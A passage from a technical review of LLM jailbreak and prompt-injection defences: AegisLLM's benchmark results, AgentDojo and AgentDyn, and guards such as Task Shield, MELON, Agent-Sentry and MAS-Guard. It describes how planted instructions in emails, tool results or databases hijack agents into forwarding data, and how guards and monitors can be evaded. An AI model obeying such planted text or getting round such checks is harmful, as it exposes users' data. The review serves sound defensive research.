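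1. MIPRO generates a set of candidate instructions and a set of candidate demonstrations for each component.
2. A statistical model starts by treating all the candidates as equally promising.
3. MIPRO tries combinations on labelled examples. The statistical model raises the weight of candidates that appear in good combinations and lowers the weight of the others.
4. MIPRO tests the candidates with the highest weights on a separate validation set and keeps the best combination.

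The search is Bayesian because the statistical model updates its estimates after each trial. MIPRO can therefore find a good combination without trying every one.

For the jailbreak test, the researchers used 50 attack prompts labelled unsafe and 50 harmless prompts labelled safe, with 20 of the 100 for training and 80 for validation. They optimised the orchestrator and the evaluator separately. In the paper's abstract, they cite "only 20 training examples" for the hazardous-knowledge test, which used a sample of the same size. Since MIPRO also uses the validation examples to choose the final prompt, the method needs 100 labelled examples, which is still very few.

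The resulting prompts are fairly plain. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, the optimised orchestrator prompt contains a generic instruction to judge whether the input is harmful, followed by ten labelled requests, seven safe and three unsafe.

The evaluator's prompt contains ten labelled replies, three of them marked unsafe. Two of the three are polite refusals, and the third is blank. The labels probably came from the requests that produced the replies. The mistake does little direct harm, because flagging a refusal just leads to another refusal. But none of the ten replies shows the evaluator a harmful answer, so its only guidance in the prompt on what one looks like is the policy and one extremist passage that the optimiser placed in the instructions.

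Cai and colleagues' experiments support the claim that a developer who has collected and labelled new attacks can revise AegisLLM's prompts with few resources. This is more modest than the "real-time adaptability to evolving attacks" that they claim. None of the experiments updates the prompts from live traffic, so AegisLLM, like MAS-Guard, adapts in rounds.

### Results on StrongREJECT and PHTest

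The jailbreak test used two benchmarks. One, StrongREJECT, consists of forbidden requests and an automated scorer that measures how much useful information a reply contains. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced it after finding that earlier scorers greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it may agree to help and then write something useless.

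Under StrongREJECT's scoring rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, a judge model decides whether the reply refuses the request, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and for other replies the two ratings determine a score between 0 and 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that StrongREJECT also comes with a model fine-tuned to do the scoring. Cai and colleagues used that version, which is based on Google's Gemma 2B. An average of 0.078 could come from a few very useful replies or from many slightly useful ones, so it doesn't mean that 7.8% of attacks succeeded.

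PHTest measures false refusals with "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which look dangerous but are not. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), PHTest has 3,260 of these prompts, compared with 250 safe prompts in the earlier XSTest. Judge models sort the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Cai and colleagues omit partial refusals, but they follow from the other two columns.

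| Defence | How it works | StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) | PHTest full compliance | PHTest partial refusal | PHTest full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own safety training | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Refusal-VPI | A modified model from a public repository | 0.177 | 87.4% | 0.6% | 12.0% |
| LLM-LAT Robust | Adversarial training on the model's internal states | 0.021 | 39.2% | 11.2% | 49.6% |
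| Circuit Breaker | Training that diverts internal states linked to harmful topics | 0.022 | 40.3% | 8.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | A separate model trained to classify harmful content | 0.039 | 80.2% | 5.9% | 13.9% |
| Self-Examination | A second model call that checks the reply | 0.030 | 49.0% | 5.0% | 46.0% |
| Self-Reminders | Extra text in the prompt that reminds the model to be safe | 0.015 | 32.6% | 11.7% | 55.7% |
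| AegisLLM | Orchestrator, responder, evaluator and deflector | 0.038 | 88.5% | 3.6% | 7.9% |

The "51% improvement" in the abstract is the fall in score from 0.078 to 0.038. The difference is only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the undefended model already scored low. Four other defences score lower than AegisLLM, but each fully refuses between 46% and 56% of harmless prompts. AegisLLM's main attraction is that it halves the score while increasing full refusals of harmless prompts by less than one percentage point.

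Llama Guard 3 is the most informative comparison because its score is practically the same as AegisLLM's. It fully refuses 13.9% of the harmless prompts, against 7.9% for AegisLLM. That difference is useful, but much smaller than the abstract's range of "18-55%" for comparable methods suggests. In the table, the other defences range from 12.0% to 55.7%. The lowest rate is for Refusal-VPI, which is hardly a serious competitor because it does worse against jailbreaks than no defence at all.

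The choice of variants also makes the two simple methods look worse. For each, the main table shows the version with the best StrongREJECT score, which is the one that refuses most often. The appendix has a version of Self-Reminders that puts the reminder after the user's text. It scores 0.041, close to AegisLLM, and fully refuses 21.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 55.7% for the version in the main table. AegisLLM still does better, but by a smaller margin, and the reminder requires no extra model calls.

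AegisLLM fully complies with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 85.8% for the undefended model. The guard alone can't easily explain this gain, because its checks can only let an answer through or replace it with a refusal, not turn a partial refusal into a full answer. The gain may come from the way DSPy formats the responder's prompt, or from chance. If the formatting affects how the responder treats harmless prompts, it may also account for some of the improvement on StrongREJECT.

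The paper also doesn't show how much dividing the system into several components contributes. Its ablation study compares versions of the system with prompts from before and after optimisation. No reported experiment removes the evaluator while keeping the orchestrator, so the value of the second check is unknown.

All of PHTest's prompts are borderline by design, so the 7.9% figure is weak evidence about refusals in ordinary traffic, which are probably rarer. The labelled attack examples came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the guard had access to the kinds of attack it was tested on.

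### Adapting to new jailbreaks

The experiment that came closest to testing the paper's claims about adaptation used the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best against the undefended model. The researchers gave the system five examples each from 5, 10 or all 15 of these attacks, then tested it on the full set.

| Attacks seen beforehand | Labelled attack examples | Refusal rate on all 15 attacks | False refusal rate on PHTest |
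|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 60.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 75 | 73.0% | 10.3% |

The first row is the most encouraging because the system had seen only a third of the attacks and could not have reached 60.7% by refusing those alone. If it refused the five attacks it had seen 73% of the time, the rate it reached after seeing all 15, then it must have refused the other ten about 55% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since Cai and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

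They also give no refusal rate for the system before it had seen any of the attacks. If it already refused half of them with its original prompts, most of the 60.7% would not be due to adaptation. The last row doesn't test generalisation, because every attack in it was familiar. Even on those attacks, the system failed to refuse 27% of the time, although some of those replies may have been useless to an attacker.

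More exposure also raised the false refusal rate, from 8.7% to 10.3%. This increase is modest compared with the 12-percentage-point gain in refusals. It would matter more if the rate kept rising as developers added new attacks every month, but a test with 15 attacks is too small to establish whether that would happen.

### WMDP as a test of disclosure

The paper uses unlearning to test for sensitive information disclosure, the second category on the OWASP list. Its main benchmark, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker might need but leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a lower score counts as better unlearning.

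With Llama-3-8B, AegisLLM reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 24.4% on cybersecurity, from 70.8% to 25.4% on biology and from 51.0% to 27.2% on chemistry. General performance also fell somewhat, from 63.1% to 58.4% accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and from 7.99 to 7.57 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation.

Most of the alternatives change the model's weights and did worse on this test. RMU, for example, cut biology accuracy to 28.3% but left cybersecurity at 48.3%. TAR reduced accuracy in all three subjects, to between 27.7% and 39.5%, but its MT-Bench score fell to 0.67. A simple filter, which like AegisLLM leaves the weights unchanged, reached 31.3% on cybersecurity and 61.2% on biology.

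The arithmetic supports a narrower claim than the "near-complete suppression of targeted knowledge" that Cai and colleagues report. When AegisLLM flags a multiple-choice question, the deflector picks an answer at random and is right a quarter of the time. When it doesn't flag the question, the responder answers as the unguarded model would. If the system flags a share *f* of the questions and the unguarded model's accuracy is *a*, the expected accuracy is *f* × 25% + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

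Before optimisation, the system flagged 67.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The formula gives 0.671 × 25% + 0.329 × 47.2%, or about 32.3%, and the measured accuracy was 31.7%. The other subjects follow the same pattern. The table uses figures from the ablation study, which differ slightly from the main results.

| Subject | Flagged before optimisation | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy | Flagged after optimisation | Expected accuracy after | Measured accuracy after |
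|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.1% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 97.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Biology | 87.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 99.1% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Chemistry | 67.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 97.3% | 25.7% | 27.2% |

The predictions are off by at most about two percentage points, although they depend on the assumption that the flagged questions are as difficult as the rest. The WMDP score therefore indirectly measures how often the system recognises that a question belongs to a listed topic. The knowledge remains in the responder, so anyone who gets a question past the checks can still access it.

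If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can reach it only through AegisLLM, blocking an answer may work as well as making the model forget it. But the comparison with RMU and TAR is uneven, because those methods try to protect a model even when an attacker has its weights, and AegisLLM offers no protection in that case.

Optimising the prompts generally improved detection. The average share of WMDP questions that AegisLLM flagged rose from 74.0% to 97.9% with Llama-3-8B, and from 68.1% to 89.6% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. False flags on MMLU also rose, from 5.4% to 8.3% with Llama and from 3.7% to 4.9% with GPT-4o, but fell with the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-72B and a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen, however, the share of biology questions flagged fell from 97.1% to 92.8%.

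GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the exam apart from Qwen, yet it flagged the fewest hazardous questions both before and after optimisation. One possible reason is that many WMDP questions, though labelled hazardous, are ordinary science that a good classifier might reasonably not flag.

### TOFU and invented private facts

The second disclosure test comes closer to personal data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers about matters such as birth year or parents' occupations. Because the authors are invented, a model can know these facts only if it was trained on the profiles. Some of the profiles form the "forget set".

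Cai and colleagues used a version of Llama-2-7B trained on all the profiles as the responder. They gave the orchestrator the names of the authors to forget, and did not optimise its prompt. The table shows the average share of forget-set questions that the system declined to answer, alongside results for an earlier method that asks a language model to identify questions about those authors.

| Model running the checks | Earlier filter | AegisLLM |
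|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.4% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B | 79.4% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B | 89.1% | 97.3% |

The advantage is large with Llama and tiny with Qwen, which suggests that a strong model needs little help with this task. The smallest forget set, 1% of the authors, covers only two people and 40 questions, so each question changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

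Cai and colleagues suspect that the small DeepSeek model does worse because reasoning models handle demonstrations badly. That might explain some of its WMDP results, but probably not its TOFU results, since the TOFU prompts were not optimised.

A more serious gap is that the results cover only questions about authors in the forget set, so a guard that refused every question would score 100%. To rule this out, the paper would need to report how often the system declined questions about the other authors, as it does for MMLU in the WMDP test.

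TOFU also doesn't test the hardest part of protecting private data, which is deciding who may see it. In the earlier example, Nadia's company lets some employees, but not a temporary worker, read the payroll files. AegisLLM's policy is a list of subjects that applies to everyone. It could block all questions about payroll, including the payroll manager's, but it has no way to check who is asking or what they are allowed to see.

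### Attacks that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments includes an instruction planted in a tool result, although the abstract of the workshop version describes AegisLLM as a defence against "prompt injection, adversarial manipulation, and information leakage". In the experiments, prompt injection means jailbreaking by the user. This fits OWASP's broad definition but differs from the indirect attack on Nadia's mailbox.

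The published design might not stop that attack. When Nadia asks for a summary of her mail, the orchestrator receives a harmless request. If a developer gave the responder a tool for reading mail, the stranger's message would reach the responder without going through the orchestrator. The evaluator would check the final reply, but by then the responder might already have forwarded the invoices. A developer could add checks on tool results and tool calls, and Cai and colleagues say their design can accommodate new roles. However, they didn't test such a version, and none of their experiments involved data theft through tools.

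The tests also lack an adaptive attacker, because all the attacks came from a static benchmark. An adaptive attacker could read the published prompts and practise against a private copy of the system, but would still have to get past both the orchestrator and the evaluator. If these use the same model and policy, as they did in the main jailbreak test, a weakness in one is likely to appear in the other, so the second check may add much less protection than the first.

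All these figures come from AegisLLM's developers, and no independent test appears to have been published. The tests used models that were current in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are probably better both at resisting jailbreaks unaided and at judging requests, so it is hard to say whether AegisLLM would add more or less protection today.

### AutoDefense and later designs

Before AegisLLM, *AutoDefense* (2024) described a system that divides the work of guarding among several language-model agents. The agents have different roles and together analyse only the reply, ignoring the wording of the attack. The researchers wanted the defence to run on small, cheap models, which had trouble following one long set of reasoning instructions. Giving each agent a narrower task reduced this problem.

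*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AutoDefense, with three agents running on LLaMA-2-13B, cut the jailbreak success rate against GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%. Adding Llama Guard as another agent reduced false alarms. The drop in jailbreak success isn't comparable with AegisLLM's much smaller one, because AutoDefense's figures are the share of attacks that succeeded against an easily jailbroken model, while AegisLLM's are the average usefulness of replies from a model that mostly resisted.

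AutoDefense's design resembles AegisLLM's evaluator without the orchestrator. AegisLLM adds a method for revising the prompts and a check on the request, which can keep the system from writing an answer it would then discard.

Dividing the work this way has become fairly common. Hossain and colleagues found that 35% of the 17 defence studies in their review used a multi-agent strategy. The survey *Agentic Web* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning guardrails", which shape what an agent thinks and tells users, from "agentic guardrails", which control what it does. By that definition, the tested version of AegisLLM is a reasoning guardrail, although its developers call it agentic.

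Later designs, including MAS-Guard, focus more on actions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) presents a framework for large production systems whose agents can take privileged actions. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a defence that uses records of its failures to revise its own checks.

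## Benchmark tests against instructions hidden in tool results

AegisLLM's tests contained no planted instructions. Testing a guard against those requires an agent that uses tools, hostile text in the data it fetches, and a score based on what the agent did. The best-known test of this kind is *AgentDojo*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

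### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with mail, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools, a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. A test case has three steps:

1. The software fills the setting with invented data and puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it during the user's task, such as the body of an email.
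2. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it finishes.
3. Ordinary code inspects the result, for example the outbox or the bank balance, to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge in the third step because an injection that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

The first version of AgentDojo paired 97 user tasks with the attacker's goals in the same setting to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900. Besides attack success rate and benign utility, the benchmark measures utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. A guard that aborts at the first suspicious message scores poorly on this measure, as it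 should, because any stranger could disable Nadia's assistant by sending it such a message.

The standard attack is a generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. In 2024 it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall and 92% of those in Slack, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. One defence, the tool filter, cut the overall rate to 7.5% by having the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. But a filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases.

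### What AgentDyn adds

AgentDojo favors guards that stop an agent from changing its plan. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to replan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Its data also contains few legitimate instructions, so a guard can score well by ignoring every instruction in a tool result. Real web pages contain many harmless instructions, such as a request to log in before paying.

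The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 test cases in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily errands. Every task contains at least one helpful instruction the agent must follow. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average and the agent has 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Another common benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), uses single-step tasks with about three tools but covers more kinds of attack, including instructions in the user's own message and in the agent's stored memory.

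The table shows results on AgentDyn for agents running on GPT-4o, in percent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Tool filter | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
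| DRIFT (plan plus a validator that can amend it) | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the agents with low attack success rates also complete very few tasks. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model fine-tuned to resist injections, had the best balance. It completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded.

The test may score strict guards too low. Agents often stopped to ask the user about an unexpected step, so the researchers instructed them to finish without asking, though a real user could have approved some of those steps. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed program, but the setup may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

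### Classifying the incoming text

PromptGuard 2 is a classifier in LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that Meta also uses in production, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). The classifier is a version of DeBERTa with 86 million parameters, which is small by current standards. When a tool fetches a page, PromptGuard 2 scores the text before the agent reads it, and the software drops the page if the score is too high (Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*).

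The DeepLearning.AI article *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks on a private Meta dataset while flagging 1% of harmless text. On AgentDyn, it only reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.2%. The classifier detects wording typical of jailbreaks, so it tends to miss injections that read like polite business requests. Meta's documentation assigns such cases to a different component.

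A correct detection can also stop the agent from finishing its task, because dropping the page removes the information the user wanted along with the attack. This is why an agent guarded by PromptGuard 2 completes 60% of AgentDyn's tasks normally but only 21% under attack. The ProtectAI classifier wrongly flags the helpful instructions as hostile, and the agent completes no tasks.

### Asking whether an action serves the user's task

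Meta relies on AlignmentCheck to catch politely worded injections. It uses a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if these diverge from the request. If Nadia has asked for a summary and the assistant starts forwarding invoices, the mismatch is visible even if the stranger's message looked innocent.

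AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in another private dataset and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. If that rate applied separately to each step, about 16% of harmless seven-step tasks would set off a false alarm. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck alone lowered the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, and adding LlamaFirewall's other scanners lowered it to 1.75%. Using all the scanners reduced task completion from 47.7% to 42.7%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for developers. Chennabasappa and colleagues still called AlignmentCheck experimental in 2025.

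Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, apply the same question to incoming text as well as to actions:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's message and stores these as the user's goals.
2. It extracts the instructions from each later message, whether that message is a tool result, the agent's plan or a proposed tool call.
3. It scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal, and ordinary software adds up the scores.
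4. If the total is zero, the shield tells the agent which instruction is out of line and reminds it of the user's goals. It also stops any tool call that fails the check.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. Task completion under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, since an agent that ignores injected instructions can continue the user's task. With a classifier in the same comparison, 8.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 21.1% of tasks.

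In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini on the Slack tasks, Jia and colleagues tested each half of the shield separately. Attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time with no shield, 7.6% when it checked only tool calls, 4.8% when it checked only tool results, and 1.0% when it checked both. Checking only tool results gave the highest completion under attack, at 63.8%. Jia and colleagues credit the reminder of the user's goals with raising completion from 43.8% to that figure, but the full shield raised it only to 50.5%.

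Task Shield is weakest when the user's request is vague. An instruction fails only if its total score is zero, so anything slightly relevant to one of the user's goals passes. If Nadia asks the assistant to deal with whatever her suppliers need, a stranger posing as a supplier can give it instructions. This may be why most of the remaining successful attacks were in banking, where 6.3% of attacks succeeded and some tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. The shield also needs extra model calls for every message, and a weak model may extract or score the instructions wrongly.

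### Running the agent again without the request

MELON detects a hijacked agent by removing the user's request and seeing whether the agent still does the same thing. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It runs the agent normally to get its next tool calls.
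2. It runs the same model a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that should need no tools.
3. It adds any tool calls from the second run to a stored list.
4. It converts the calls to numerical representations and raises an alarm if a call from the normal run closely resembles one on the list.

Suppose Nadia asks an agent to summarize her email, and during the normal run it proposes forwarding her invoices. If the agent also proposes this in a second run without her request, the idea must have come from the email. MELON keeps a list of the second run's tool calls because, in the normal run, the agent may finish the summary first and follow the injected instruction several steps later. MELON compares only the tool calls, since the accompanying text often differs between runs even when the action is the same. A tool call in the second run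 isn't enough to raise an alarm, because the agent may have resisted the injection in the normal run.

When MELON was combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, 0.32% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against a GPT-4o agent, which completed 68.7% of tasks under attack. The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but MELON relies on how models tend to behave and on a similarity threshold, so it does not offer guarantees like those of FIDES.

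False alarms occur when the second run proposes what the user wanted, which seems most likely when the user has asked the agent to follow a document. For example, if Nadia asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, both runs may propose the payment. Missed attacks occur when the two runs respond differently to the same planted text. The second run also adds a model call at every step.

### Turning rules and past behaviour into checks

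All these guards have to infer what is allowed from the user's request. If a company has written rules, a guard can use those instead, and *GuardAgent* (2024) describes an agent that turns them into code. It uses stored examples to plan the check, then writes a short program and runs it on the action another agent proposes. It made the right decision more than 98% of the time on a benchmark of access rules for healthcare agents, and more than 83% of the time on a benchmark of safety rules for web agents. ShieldAgent, the slower guard mentioned earlier, also derives checkable rules from policy documents.

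This approach fits the case of the temporary worker and the payroll files, where the decision depends on who is asking. But a wrongly translated rule will produce wrong decisions. The two benchmarks also test whether a guard enforces stated rules, not whether it notices planted instructions.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, learn the rules from an agent's past legitimate runs. Forwarding a message and then deleting it, for example, is possible for an email agent but unusual, and may be an attacker hiding the traces. Agent-Sentry records where each value in a tool call came from and applies up to three checks:

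1. A small classifier compares the sequence of calls and the origins of their values with past runs, then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear calls, ordinary code allows sensitive values, such as addresses, if they are already known and come from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges whatever is left against the user's request.

Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. It blocked over 96% on a larger set that Sequeira and colleagues built themselves, but the user requests in that set state sensitive details such as recipients directly, which makes the decision easier. The agent reports where the values it uses came from, so a hijacked agent might report falsely, and the researchers say they don't fully trust these reports on their own. Agent-Sentry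 also doesn't try to stop jailbreaks or slanted summaries.

### How MAS-Guard works

*MAS-Guard*, which researchers at Oracle published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas and extends them to applications in which several agents work together. Its local layer consists of the three reviewers described earlier, which the paper calls experts. All run on the open model Gemma 4, whatever model the agents use. Each handles one type of event:

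| Event | What the expert looks for | Response if it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Direct injection or a jailbreak | Block |
| Tool result | Instructions planted for the agent | Block |
| Tool call, unless the developer has marked the tool as read-only | An action that does not fit the user's intent | Ask the user to confirm |

A second layer covers the whole application. For each agent, the developer writes a charter that states the agent's role, the formats and topics it may receive and send, and its permitted capabilities. A configuration called the control plane assigns charters to running agents, lists which agents may contact each other and specifies what happens after a violation. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, while a language model judges whether a message's content fits the charters.

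The paper's example is an application that retrieves statistics about departments and emails a summary to a recipient the user has named. A coordinating agent gives the query to a database agent and the delivery to an email agent. Suppose an attacker has planted text in the database to have private records sent elsewhere:

1. The coordinator passes the query to the database agent, a route that the control plane allows.
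2. The database returns its result. The expert for tool results reads it first, and should block it if it recognises the planted instruction.
3. If the expert misses the instruction, the database agent may try to contact the email service directly. That route is not on the list, so ordinary code rejects the message.
4. The hijacked agent may instead send its demand through the coordinator. The email agent's charter forbids requests to write to anyone the user has not authorised, so the content check can block the message there.
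5. If the email agent still proposes to send something, the third expert judges whether that fits what the user wanted.

When checks return different verdicts, the system applies the most restrictive one. From most to least restrictive, the verdicts are block, require confirmation, give the agent feedback, and allow. If the third expert calls only for confirmation but a charter check returns a block, the email isn't sent. One mistaken check can therefore stop legitimate work. To limit this, the researchers instructed the experts to allow ambiguous cases and tuned their prompts to keep false alarms at or below 1%.

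The third expert checks whether an action suits the task, but not whether the destination is authorised. If Nadia had asked the assistant to email a summary to her manager and a stranger changed only the address, this expert might not flag the message, and the charter would have to stop it. The exemption for read-only tools is also risky, because a developer might well mark a tool that loads web pages as read-only even though it can send data out. If the system-level checks exceed their time limit (45 seconds in the tests), the system lets the event through.

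### MAS-Guard's results

The researchers tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three agent models. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with the guard.

| Benchmark | What counts as success for the attacker | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | A compromised agent hijacks, disrupts or leaks from a group | 24.0 → 11.0 | 40.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 26.6 |
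| AgentLeak | Sensitive data appears in any monitored channel | 23.1 → 5.0 | 24.9 → 3.8 | 42.8 → 17.0 |
| ASB | The agent runs the attacker's tool | 44.6 → 13.2 | 43.4 → 11.9 | 70.8 → 13.8 |
| OmniLeak | Data exposure, scored by severity | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 16.3 → 0.1 |
| OverThink | The agent uses at least twice as much reasoning | 34.5 → 0.0 | 36.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| TAMAS | The attacker's objective, across several attack types | 7.6 → 2.5 | 15.2 → 5.6 | 33.2 → 8.5 |
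| Overall | Average weighted by number of cases | 27.1 → 4.8 | 30.6 → 4.2 | 30.9 → 8.8 |

Guarding the agents cut the overall attack success rate by 82.3% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 86.3% for Muse-Glimmer and 71.5% for Grok-4.3. These averages depend heavily on OverThink, which supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks and only tests whether planted text makes a model waste computation. Without OverThink, the reductions are about 68%, 76% and 71%, and the guarded agents still fall for 7.5%, 6.4% and 13.6% of attacks. On the other five benchmarks, attacks on the unguarded Grok-4.3 succeed 48% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 27% for Muse-Glimmer. Grok-4.3's overall unguarded rate is close to theirs only because it resists OverThink completely.

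The paper requires a guard to preserve utility, meaning that the guarded agent's score on harmless tasks must not fall below the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval. MAS-Guard met this requirement overall with all three models. Completion fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, from 50.7% to 50.2% and from 59.0% to 58.4%. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it passed by half a percentage point.

This is a reasonable way to exclude large losses, but the threshold is easier to meet on a smaller test because the interval is wider. ACIArena has only 99 harmless tasks, so a guard could lose almost nine points there and still pass. The criterion also doesn't cover utility under attack, which the researchers left for later work. In one ASB case, someone had appended a hostile instruction to the user's message, and MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, which stopped both the attack and the user's research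 task.

The table compares the guards for GPT-5.6-Terra, in percent. To pass the criterion, a guard had to complete at least 47.9% of harmless tasks.

| Guard | Method | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| MAS-Guard | Experts, charters and control plane | 4.8 | 48.4 |
| FIDES | Hides untrusted data from the planner | 8.2 | 43.3 |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text | 9.0 | 45.1 |
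| ToolSafe | Model that judges tool calls | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| AgentDoG | Model that judges the run so far | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | Newer version of AgentDoG | 19.1 | 37.7 |
| LlamaFirewall | PromptGuard 2, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield, a code scanner | 22.1 | 48.5 |
| Sandwich | Adds a reminder after untrusted text | 26.3 | 50.1 |
| ACI-Sentinel | Removes irrelevant parts of replies | 27.8 | 47.2 |

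MAS-Guard has the lowest overall attack rate with every model. With Grok-4.3, AgentDoG's rate is close to MAS-Guard's (9.5% compared with 8.8%), but AgentDoG cuts completion from 59.0% to 26.3%. In one example of how such losses happen, a user had authorised an email listing five departments, but AgentDoG-1.5 blocked the internal message that carried the list, so the email agent told the recipient that the data wasn't available.

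MAS-Guard often isn't the best defense on individual benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-Terra, FIDES allows 1.2% of attacks on ACIArena and none on AgentLeak, compared with 11.0% and 5.0% for MAS-Guard, and FIDES passes the utility criterion on both. FIDES does badly on ASB, where it allows 39.3% of attacks, partly because many of them are in the user's message, which FIDES trusts by design. The comparison may understate FIDES's performance, because the researchers describe reproducing how it hides data but don't mention the policy check before each tool call, which provides its guarantee.

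### Which parts of MAS-Guard do the work

The researchers ran MAS-Guard with different parts switched off, again with GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Active parts | Overall attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed checks of routes, formats and capabilities | 26.4% |
| Content checks against the charters | 21.7% |
| Experts | 7.8% |
| Experts and fixed checks | 7.7% |
| Experts and content checks | 5.1% |
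| All three | 4.8% |

The experts account for most of the improvement, especially on ASB and OverThink, where a single agent works. Content checks matter more when agents exchange messages. Adding them to the experts reduced the attack success rate from 23.8% to 12.0% on ACIArena and from 10.2% to 4.4% on AgentLeak. In one AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a colleague an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number. The experts detected no attack, but the charter check blocked the disclosure. The same kind of check also blocked a legitimate request for a document that contained only authorised information.

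Fixed checks add little protection, because most of these attacks use permitted routes and formats. They may help more in an application with stricter rules, and they have almost no overhead.

The charters also gave MAS-Guard an advantage over its rivals. The researchers had an AI coding assistant write them from each benchmark's documentation and a separate set of sample cases. The ACIArena charter prohibits disclosing the invented identity that the benchmark's attackers try to extract. For AgentLeak, software built a new charter for every case from the benchmark's own lists of allowed and forbidden data. The researchers acknowledge that the AgentLeak result shows MAS-Guard enforcing a fully specified privacy policy. A company would have to write such a policy itself and would probably leave gaps.

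The tests also had no user to answer requests for confirmation, so the software withheld every action that needed approval, as if a user had refused each one. A user who approved everything would let more attacks through, but would also let the software complete more harmless tasks.

### Fixed attacks and incomparable scores

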